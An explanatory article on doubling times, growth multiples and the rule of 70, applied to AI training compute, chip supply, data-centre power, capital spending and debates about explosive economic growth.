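# Doubling times and growth rates for AI compute and economic output: when growth counts as explosive

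## Converting growth rates into doubling times and multiples

A quantity's growth rate is its proportional change over a year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on both measures because they compare things that grow at very different speeds. The computation used to train leading language models has multiplied by about 5 each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asks whether advanced AI could raise that 3 percent to 30 percent.

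A few lines of algebra can convert "5 times a year", "3 percent a year" and "doubles every two or three years" into a common unit. But intuitions formed on small percentages are badly wrong for large ones, and so is the best-known shortcut.

### Compute and output

In AI, "compute" can mean either a total amount of computation or the capacity to perform it. The total is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses in a training run (the process that fits a model to its data). It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying numbers with a decimal point. Capacity is the number of operations that a chip, or a building full of chips, can perform each second. A cluster that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day performs about 10^20 in total, or one petaflop/s-day. AI Impacts, a research group, describes how operations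 were counted in one early series of estimates that used this unit. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, whatever its numerical precision, and the total is an estimate of the operations actually performed, which is lower than what the hardware could do at its theoretical peak.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre in late 2026, has a capacity of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

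Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Economists calculate it by multiplying the quantity of each good and service by its price and adding up the results, according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *Measuring the Size of the Economy*. They count only final products, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries.

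GDP depends on prices, so it can rise in a year when a country produces nothing extra. "Real" output removes price changes to measure only the change in quantities. If the money value of output rises by 6 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, real output has grown by 1.06/1.03 − 1, or 2.9 percent. The World Bank put GWP at about $180 trillion in 2025, in constant 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects real growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

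### Logarithmic scales and the word "explosive"

A quantity that grows at a constant rate gains more each year than the year before, because the same percentage applies to a larger base. On a chart with a linear scale, such a series stays close to the bottom axis for most of its length and then rises steeply. The bend means very little, because removing the last ten years and rescaling the chart produces the same bend ten years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall, the 2020 value would sit a hundredth of a millimetre above the axis, and every model from the first few years would look like zero.

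On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios have equal height, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A constant growth rate therefore appears as a straight line, and a higher rate makes the line steeper. The line gets steeper over time if the growth rate rises and flatter if it falls. This is why nearly every chart of AI compute uses a logarithmic axis and "log-linear" fits (straight lines through the logarithms of the data) are the usual way to estimate a trend.

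Growth at a constant rate is exponential, whether the rate is 0.1 percent or 400 percent, and it never reaches infinity. A quantity that grows 400 percent a year is multiplied by 5 each year, so after fifty years it has 35 more digits. No supply of chips or electricity could match that, but the number is still finite. Some other curves reach infinity on a particular date because their growth rate keeps rising as the quantity gets larger.

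The word "explosive" can refer to the rate of growth or to the shape of the curve. Davidson uses "explosive growth" for a rate, world output growing by 30 percent a year. An economy could keep to that rate indefinitely and trace a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The same report also examines a model by his colleague David Roodman in which the economy grows ever faster, and "explosive" there describes the shape. Growth can be explosive in one sense but not the other. Training compute growing fivefold a year is far above any threshold proposed for output, yet a constant fivefold rate is plain exponential growth. An ancient economy whose growth rose from 0.01 percent a year to 0.02 percent as it got bigger would have been barely growing by modern standards, but its curve could still have had the explosive shape.

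### From a rate to a doubling time

Write g for the annual growth rate as a fraction, so that 3 percent is 0.03. After one year a quantity X has become X × (1 + g), after two years X × (1 + g) × (1 + g), and after n years it has grown by the multiple

(1 + g)^n

To find the doubling time T, set this multiple equal to 2 and take natural logarithms of both sides. That gives T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and so

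T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. At 3 percent a year the result is 0.693/0.02956, or 23.4 years. For any other multiple, replace the 2. Matt Clancy, an economist, ends his debate on AI and growth with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu by proposing that they meet again once GDP per person has tripled (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection*). With ln 3 in the numerator, that meeting is 55 years away if output per person grows at 2 percent and 6 years away if it grows at 20 percent.

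The same algebra converts doubling times and multiples into growth rates. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, and one observed twice, n years apart, grows by an average of (later value / earlier value)^(1/n) − 1 a year. The World Bank estimates GWP for 2015 at about $133 trillion in the same constant dollars. The 2025 figure of $180 trillion is 1.35 times as large, and the tenth root of 1.35 is 1.031, so the economy grew by about 3.1 percent a year. Dividing the total gain of 35 percent by ten years gives 3.5 percent, which is too high because it leaves out compounding.

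Growth models that use calculus state growth as a continuous rate r, so that a quantity X grows to X × e^(rt) after t years. The continuous rate is related to the annual rate g by r = ln(1 + g), and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. The two rates are nearly equal for ordinary economic growth, since 3 percent a year is a continuous rate of 2.96 percent. They differ more at 30 percent a year, which is a continuous rate of 26.2 percent, while a continuous rate of 30 percent compounds to 35 percent over a year. The difference is much larger for compute, where an annual rate of 400 percent means multiplication by 5 and a continuous rate of 400 percent would mean multiplication by about 55.

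Percentage increases and multiples are easy to confuse. A quantity that "grows 5× a year" grows by 400 percent, because the percentage covers only the increase. BOND, an investment firm, labels a chart of Epoch AI's training-compute data "+360% / Year", which is a multiple of 4.6. Epoch AI itself gives 4.4× a year for AI models since 2010, which is an increase of 340 percent a year and a doubling every 5.6 months. Reading BOND's label as 3.6× would understate total growth over ten years by a factor of nearly 12.

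AI researchers also measure growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Annual growth in OOMs is log10(1 + g). Epoch AI states several of its trends in all three units. Training compute grows 5× a year, so it doubles every 5.2 months and gains 0.7 OOMs a year. Performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, which is 1.49× a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, or 0.17 OOMs a year. OOMs are convenient because they add up over time, so at 0.7 OOMs a year, a ten-thousandfold increase (4 OOMs) takes 4/0.7, or 5.7 years.

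### Where the rule of 70 fails

A common shortcut for estimating doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works because ln(1 + g) is close to g when g is small, so the exact doubling time, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), is close to 0.693/g. This gives a rule of 69.3, but ln(1 + g) is smaller than g by about g²/2, so the true doubling time is slightly longer than that rule predicts. Rounding up to 70 makes the rule almost exact around 2 percent growth.

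At 3 percent annual growth, the rule of 70 gives a doubling time of 23.3 years, close to the exact 23.4. At 30 percent it gives 2.3 years, but the exact answer is 2.6, which would require dividing 79 instead of 70. At 400 percent, or fivefold growth a year, it gives 0.175 of a year, about 2 months, but compute growing at that rate takes 5.2 months to double. A 2-month doubling time would mean that compute was growing more than fiftyfold a year. At every rate above about 2 percent, the rule understates the doubling time and so makes growth look faster than it is. Dividing 69.3 by the continuous growth rate in percent is exact at any speed. For fivefold annual growth, that rate is 161 percent, and 69.3/161 gives 0.43 of a year, or 5.2 months.

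| Annual growth | Doubling time | By the rule of 70 | Multiple after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 35.0 years | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.69 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 23.3 years | 1.34 | 2.09 | 4.38 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 2.59 | 10.8 | 117 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 13.8 | 706 | 498,000 |
| 100% (2× a year) | 1 year | 8.4 months | 1,024 | 34 million | 1.1 × 10^15 |
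| 400% (5× a year) | 5.2 months | 2.1 months | 9.8 million | 3.0 × 10^17 | 8.9 × 10^34 |

Davidson's round figures, a doubling every 20–30 years at 3 percent and every 2–3 years at 30 percent, agree with the exact ones. The doubling times at the two rates differ by a factor of about nine, but the multiples differ by far more. Over 25 years, an economy growing at 3 percent roughly doubles, while one growing at 30 percent becomes 706 times as large. The large entries towards the bottom right of the table are calculated by assuming that a rate holds for the whole period. For compute, they are mostly a reason to expect that nobody will sustain the rate for that long.

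A year at ten times the growth rate is worth less than ten years at the original rate. Clancy and Besiroglu discuss a decade of 20 percent annual growth in output per person, which Clancy equates with about 90 years of progress at 2 percent. The exact figure is 10 × ln(1.2)/ln(1.02), or 92 years. By the same calculation, a year at 30 percent is worth 8.9 years at 3 percent.

### Combining rates

Many quantities in this subject are products. Real output is population times output per person, and the compute in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times how long they run. When the factors grow, their annual multiples multiply, so the logarithms of those multiples add. If population grows by 1 percent a year and output per person by 2 percent, real output is multiplied by 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302 each year, which is growth of 3.02 percent. At rates this low, adding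 the percentages gives almost the same answer.

At the growth rates found in AI, adding percentages instead of multiplying growth factors substantially understates the total. Epoch AI found that three factors drove the growth of training compute: hardware speed grew by 1.41× a year, hardware quantity by 1.69× and the length of training runs by 1.53×. Adding the three percentages (41, 69 and 53) gives 163 percent, or 2.6× a year, while multiplying the factors gives 3.6×. Natural logarithms also give each factor's share of the growth, which is unclear from the raw multiples. The logarithms are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which sum to 1.29, so hardware quantity accounts for 0.52/1.29, or about 40 percent, of the total.

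Epoch AI directly estimated that training compute grew 4.17× a year, more than the 3.6× obtained by multiplying the annual growth multiples of its three factors. The estimates differ because some models lack data on some factors, so the three trends came from partly different sets of models. When Epoch AI multiplied the factors only for models with data on all three and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.27× a year, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the direct estimate.

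The growth multiple of a ratio is the numerator's multiple divided by the denominator's, and its logarithm is the difference between their logarithms. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled (Epoch AI's *AI scaling*). The average chip therefore became about 2/1.65, or 1.21, times as powerful, a gain of about 21 percent rather than the 35 percent found by subtracting the two growth rates.

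The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their current shares, and it moves towards the fastest part's rate as that part's share rises. Suppose a sector makes up 1 percent of an economy and doubles every year while everything else grows at 2 percent. Total growth in the first year is just under 3 percent. If relative prices stayed fixed and both rates held, the sector would be half of the economy within seven years. Total growth can therefore be ordinary while one part is growing fast enough to soon dominate the economy, and it can change over time even if each part grows at a constant rate.

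### How a small error in the rate grows

If a forecaster expects the world economy to grow at 3.5 percent a year from $180 trillion, but it grows at 3 percent, the forecast for fifty years ahead is about $1,005 trillion and the outcome about $789 trillion, so the forecast is 27 percent too high. After n years, the ratio of forecast to outcome is the ratio of the two annual multiples raised to the power n, here (1.035/1.03)^n. This ratio also grows exponentially, though more slowly than the economy. The forecast is 13 percent too high after 25 years and 62 percent too high after a century.

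With compute the same process takes a few years. In 2024 Epoch AI summarised recent growth in training compute as 4–5× a year and checked the range by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4× a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken 1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and at 5× a year, 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 came out that month, and its estimated training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP falls between the two. Either rate therefore works well enough over less than three years. But the two projections differ by a factor of (5/4)^10, about 9, over ten years and by a factor of 265 over 25 years. Most readers would probably see little difference between the rates if they were stated as doubling times of 6 months and 5.2 months.

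It is usually safer to forecast when a trend will reach a given level than how high it will be in a given year, because an error in the growth rate affects the date much less. The time needed to grow by a multiple M is ln M / ln(1 + g), in which the growth rate g appears only once. A thousandfold increase in compute takes 5.0 years at 4× a year and 4.3 years at 5×.

### Common slips

Averaging percentages is the most common mistake, though it often makes little difference. The IMF's three growth figures for 2025 to 2027 average 3.33 percent, and the correct calculation, which multiplies 1.035, 1.031 and 1.034 and takes the cube root, also gives 3.33 percent. The error is larger when growth rates vary widely. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that new AI chips add each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since. One year at 6× followed by one at 2.5× is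 a 15× increase, or 3.9× a year. The ordinary average of 6 and 2.5 is 4.25, which would give an 18× increase over two years.

Doubling times are easy to misread because fast trends are given in months and slow trends in years. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months and chip performance per dollar every 1.7 years, so the first doubling time is about a quarter as long as the second, even though 5.2 is the larger number. Converting a monthly growth rate to an annual one also requires compounding. Fivefold growth a year, roughly the rate for training compute, is a 400 percent increase, or 14.4 percent a month, but multiplying 14.4 by twelve gives only 173 percent. Fivefold annual growth is also 49.5 percent a quarter, so training compute grows about as much in three months as chip performance per dollar does in a year.

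An annualised level is easy to mistake for a growth rate because both are stated per year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid almost $10 billion for computing between July and September 2026. Epoch AI also expresses this as an annualised figure of nearly $40 billion, which is a level calculated by multiplying one quarter's spending by four. Spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023. Annualising a growth rate means raising the quarterly multiple to the fourth power, so Broadcom's doubling in one quarter would be a sixteenfold increase if it continued for a year, though one quarter is no reason to think that it will.

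Point gains on capability indices can also be confused with percentages or multiples. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A score that gains the same number of points each year has no constant doubling time.

When a source gives both a doubling time and a total, checking one against the other can reveal an inconsistency. Besiroglu tells Clancy that the compute used to train AI systems doubled every six months over the past decade, "increasing by roughly 100-million-fold". Ten years contain twenty six-month periods, and 2^20 is about one million, a hundredth of the total he gives. A 100-million-fold increase in ten years would need a doubling every 4.5 months, or growth of 6.3× a year instead of 4×. Clancy repeats the larger number in his reply as evidence that a vast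 increase in compute has not yet sped up the economy, a point that would also hold for a millionfold increase.

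## Measuring the growth of AI compute and projecting it to its limits

AI companies publish little about how much compute they use, so most growth rates are estimates by outsiders, especially Epoch AI. These estimates cover several quantities. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips about threefold, and the speed of the leading clusters about 2.5-fold. All three rates can be correct at the same time, but they cannot all continue indefinitely, because a training run cannot use more chips than exist.

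### Fitting a line to the logarithms

Two observations are enough to calculate a growth rate, but the answer then depends entirely on those two. With more observations, analysts take the natural logarithm of each compute figure C and fit the straight line

ln C = a + bt

where t is time in years. The slope b is the continuous growth rate, and e^b is the annual multiple. The standard method, least squares, chooses the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points. If y stands for ln C, and ȳ and t̄ are averages, the slope is

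b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

When a trend is fitted to logarithms, an error by a factor of two counts the same for a small model as for a large one. If it were fitted to the raw numbers, the result would depend mostly on the two or three largest models.

The measured growth rate of the largest AI data centre depends on the starting point and method, because the series of records is so short. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the first record-holder, a Google site, had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and that Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 when it took the record in late May 2026. Those two figures alone imply growth of 3.5× a year. Starting the series three weeks later, with the 100,000 H100-equivalents of Colossus 1, lowers the rate to 3.2×. A regression through all the record-holders gives 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months.

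The uncertainty comes partly from having only about ten data points and partly from errors in each. Epoch AI expects its capacity figures for record-holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 percent of the time, and their opening dates to be within three months. To test the effect of such errors, its researchers randomly altered the data 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, or from a doubling every ten months to one every five. They call this an illustrative range rather than a confidence interval, and it does not account for the possibility that they missed a large site.

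An error that affects every point in the same proportion moves the line up or down without changing its slope. This helps because the levels are uncertain. Epoch AI first estimated that chip companies had delivered about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, but later put the number sold through 2025 at 20.2 million. A few months of extra sales can explain only part of the difference.

The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. A fit to all notable models has plenty of data, but it includes small specialised systems, and how many of these there are may change from year to year. A fit to only record-setting models follows the frontier, but a record cannot fall, so a slowdown appears only as a longer wait for the next point. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If so, an analyst who refitted the record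 series in mid-2027 would have almost no new points and would get nearly the same slope as in 2026, despite a year with hardly any growth.

A compromise is to take the largest N models at each point in time. When Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into its sources, it tried the top 5, 10 and 15 models and found no statistically significant differences between the slopes. Starting the series in 2017, 2018 or 2019 also made little difference. The 4–5× range that Epoch AI recommended in 2024 held for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies.

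### Training runs

Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. In 2022 it found that training compute for notable models had grown about 4× a year since 2010. The difference is weak evidence that growth has accelerated, because the two figures cover different groups of models and 4× lies at the edge of the newer interval.

The fitted rate is easy to check by hand. Estimated training compute rose from 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest known training run, which xAI released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or 4.0× a year (25^(12/28)). If the true increase were twice as large, the rate would be 5.3× a year, and if it were half as large, 3.0×. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020 instead gives 4.3×. These results are all compatible with the fitted rate, though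 the two central estimates, 4.0× and 4.3×, are towards the bottom of its range.

The check cannot be repeated for 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, their leading models in September. If training compute had kept growing 4–5× a year after Grok 4, the largest run by then would have used 2.5–3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Chip sales and satellite pictures can show that a company had enough hardware for such a run, but not how it divided that hardware among training one model, running experiments and serving customers.

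### The stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates the installed stock of AI compute from quarterly sales of each type of chip, converted into H100-equivalents. By its count, total capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Nvidia chips provide over 60 percent of that capacity. The quality of the sales data varies. Epoch AI calls its figures for Amazon's older chips "more speculative" and warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei too literally.

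The seven-month doubling time is an average over the whole period, and growth was much faster at the start. The sales table's entries for Nvidia and Google total about 91,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, nearly a sixfold rise. Since 2024, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months.

If additions to the stock grow by a constant multiple each year, the stock's growth approaches the same multiple, because older chips become a negligible part of the total. A stock that grew 3.3× a year on average should therefore be slowing towards 2.5×, and it seems to have done so. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of computing capacity over a year at 2.6×, a doubling every 8.7 months.

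Epoch AI finds some sign that additions are still slowing, but the effect is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship its Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

### The largest clusters

A cluster, or AI supercomputer, is a set of chips connected so they can work on one job. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. The leading systems' power requirements and hardware costs doubled every year. The dataset covers only 10–20 percent of world capacity, so the ranking of individual systems is less certain than the trend.

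More recent data on whole sites show faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since August 2024 the computing record has grown 3.3× a year, while the power record has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3× a year. These data differ from the earlier figures in the period they cover and in what they measure, since a data centre can serve many users at once and need not work as a single cluster.

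| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Installed stock of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity added each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.0× | 12 months |
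| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |

Training compute has grown faster than the hardware because developers have also run their hardware for longer and combined clusters. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

### Spending, better chips, longer runs and power

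Growth in training compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs has grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. They spread the purchase price of hardware over its useful life and charged each run for its share. If costs grow 2.4× a year and performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, compute grows by 2.4 × 1.49, or about 3.6× a year. Spending accounts for roughly 70 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending.

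The product is less than 5×, which is unsurprising because the three rates cover different periods. The 49 percent is also an average over what customers bought each quarter, and customers do not always buy the chips with the most performance per dollar. Epoch AI notes that some of Google's chips offer more performance per dollar than Nvidia's, which carry a high profit margin, although most of the spending goes to Nvidia. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips has grown at about the same rate over the long run. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, a gain of 1.49× a year over nine years.

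The other, physical split is into the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Multiplying it by the first split would count the same growth twice, because spending already includes the cost of running the same chips for longer.

The contribution from longer training runs is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8× a year since 2020 and attributes about a third of that growth to longer runs. But it also estimates that run length grows about 1.4× a year, which would account for only about a fifth of the growth on a log scale (ln 1.4 / ln 4.8). The earlier estimate of 1.53× a year, from Epoch AI's three-way split, would give a larger share. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall to between 2.8× a year (if longer runs account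 for a third of log growth) and 3.4× a year (if they contribute a factor of 1.4).

Power growth provides a check on these figures, because computing capacity is power multiplied by efficiency. The largest data centre's computing capacity grows 3.3× a year and its power capacity 2.3×, which implies that efficiency improves by about 43 percent a year. That is close to the rate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. The older figures for clusters, 2.5× for computing capacity and 2.0× for power, imply a gain of only 25 percent.

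### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods let developers train more capable models on the same hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

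One simple measure of algorithmic progress is the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Algorithmic progress reduced it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore grew 2.55× a year (the seventh root of 700), and the compute needed halved about every nine months. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that training compute requirements have fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, a threefold annual gain in efficiency.

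The estimates agree closely, but the margin of error is wide. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives a halving time of 8 months with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of between 5.3× and 1.8× a year. It also lists a tenfold annual fall in the cost of training to equal performance. Cheaper chips account for some of that fall, but dividing by the 1.49× improvement in performance per dollar still leaves 6.7×, which is above the interval's upper limit of 5.3×.

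"Effective compute" combines hardware and methods by multiplying them:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Growth in physical compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply because efficiency applies to every operation. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the base year's matches a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. Physical growth of 5× and efficiency growth of 2.55× therefore give 12.8× a year. At the low end, 4× and 1.8× give about 7×, and at the high end, 5× and 5.3× give about 26×. After three years, the low and high forecasts differ by a factor of about 50, mostly because they assume different rates of efficiency growth.

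The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But a method that helps in very large runs may save nothing at the scale of GPT-2, and one that works well on small models may help less on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a fuller account would have to allow for the effect of scale, and also for what models can do beyond predicting text. The base-year comparison is also increasingly hypothetical. Nobody in 2019 could have run 10^29 FLOP with 2019 methods, so the effective compute of a current model is extrapolated, not measured.

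### The money ceiling

Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute. For each constraint, projecting the trend to its ceiling gives a date by which growth must have slowed, though it could slow earlier.

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025 and that they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77 percent. Not all of this is for AI, and the plans date from the first-quarter results. Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so the 2026 total will probably be higher.

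World output is about $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, the appropriate comparison for companies that buy equipment at current prices. It is 166 times $725 billion, and

ln 166 / ln 1.77 = 5.11 / 0.571 = 8.9 years

At 77 percent growth a year, four companies' capital spending would equal the world's output in about 2035. If nominal output grows 5 percent a year, the date would be less than a year later. The date depends more on how fast spending grows. If the four companies' spending reaches $775 billion in 2026, growth would be 89 percent and spending would equal world output in eight years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in early 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. That is roughly 60 percent a year, at which rate it would take about eleven years.

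No economy could devote everything it produces to data centres, so the practical ceiling is much lower. The world invests about a quarter of its output in buildings, machines and infrastructure. If the four companies' spending kept growing at 77 percent a year, it would equal all of that investment after six and a half years.

Companies' own finances impose an earlier limit. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they must borrow, sell shares, draw on savings or earn more. Still, Campbell Hutcheson concluded in a case study of Anthropic for Epoch AI that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute. But the study covers only one company, whose revenue was rising very fast, and companies will ask lenders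 for much larger sums if the trend continues.

### The electricity ceiling

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre by power in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) available to its computing equipment. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI infers such figures from visible cooling equipment or, where it can, from the number and type of chips, and expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

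The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, an average of about 3,500 gigawatts (GW), or 3,400 times the capacity of New Carlisle. Growing by a factor of 3,400 takes 11.7 doublings. If power kept doubling every year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, one cluster would need all the world's electricity in about twelve years, or in just under ten years if power doubled every ten months.

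AI as a whole would reach the limit sooner. Epoch AI estimates that total AI power capacity was about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If chip capacity keeps growing 2.6× a year and efficiency 1.4×, power demand grows about 1.9× a year. Demand would then reach the present world supply in less than eight years, or in about eight years if supply grows 3 percent a year.

Total data-centre electricity consumption has grown far more slowly. The International Energy Agency puts it at about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17 percent. It projects about 945 TWh for 2030, which would require growth of 14 percent a year. These totals include ordinary computing, such as websites, storage and business software, which is growing more slowly than AI. Capacity also differs from consumption because sites do not always run at full power and many open partway through a year.

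Even so, the agency's projection and the AI trend cannot both hold until 2030. At 1.9× a year, 30 GW would grow to more than 650 GW by the end of 2030. At full load, that would use nearly 6,000 TWh a year, six times the 945 TWh projected for all data centres. If AI used all 945 TWh and ran continuously, it would draw about 108 GW, which means growth of 29 percent a year from the 2025 level. If efficiency also improved by 40 percent a year, computing capacity could still grow 1.8× a year, doubling every 14 months instead of every nine.

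Construction plans fall between the two. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be growth of about 1.7× a year from New Carlisle in November 2026, below the recent 2.3×. Developers could still announce a larger project, since the fastest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The slowdown is shorter when measured by computing capacity. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion and a site at Cedar Rapids to bring the record back to its trend around the start of 2028. Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents would make average growth since August 2024 about 3.1× a year.

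Several researchers at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than many people think. Another Epoch AI study describes a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, so that no single grid connection has to supply it all. This avoids local power shortages but does not increase the world's electricity supply. An extrapolation from the supercomputer data that Human Progress reprints has the largest single system needing 9 GW in 2030 and costing hundreds of billions of dollars. If the largest system's power doubled every year from New Carlisle's level, it would reach 9 GW at the end of 2029, so construction has so far kept pace with the extrapolation.

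### Chips and time

Chip supply can limit the growth of AI compute before money or electricity does. According to Epoch AI, the tightest constraints in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the supply of the fast memory it uses. Longterm Wiki also ranks both as greater bottlenecks than silicon wafer production.

Frontier companies have increased their compute faster than the world's chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI notes that most AI compute is still outside these companies, but their share may become much larger within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on total chip production. Production would have to accelerate to maintain the old pace, when AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

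By a rough calculation, a training run the size of Grok 4's, spread over 100 days, would need about 0.4 percent of the AI chips sold through 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak. At a third of that speed, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 could have performed all of Grok 4's training in about ten hours, which is about 0.4 percent of 100 days. But if training compute grows 5× a year while the stock of chips grows 2.6×, the share nearly doubles every year, and a 100-day run would need every AI chip in the world after about eight years.

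Longer runs would postpone that date, but only slightly. A developer who starts training early has to commit to the chips and methods of the time, and a rival who waits can start with better ones. Suppose that the quality of the available chips and methods improves at a continuous rate r, and that a developer must finish by a fixed date. A run of length T then achieves an amount proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

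which is largest when T = 1/r. With chips improving 1.49× a year per dollar and algorithms 2.55×, r is 1.34 and the best length is about nine months. If algorithms stood still, it would be two and a half years. Developers can upgrade partway through a run, so the formula exaggerates the penalty for an early start, but it helps to explain why Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. A run that takes three months today would reach a year after about four years of growth at 1.4× a year.

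### How far efficiency can extend the trend

All these ceilings apply to dollars, watts and chips rather than to the results AI developers want. If the power supply stopped growing, a 40 percent annual gain in hardware efficiency would still double computing capacity about every two years once operators replaced their old chips. Adding algorithmic gains of 2.55× a year would raise the growth of effective compute to about 3.6× a year, which is much less than 12.8× but still a doubling every six and a half months.

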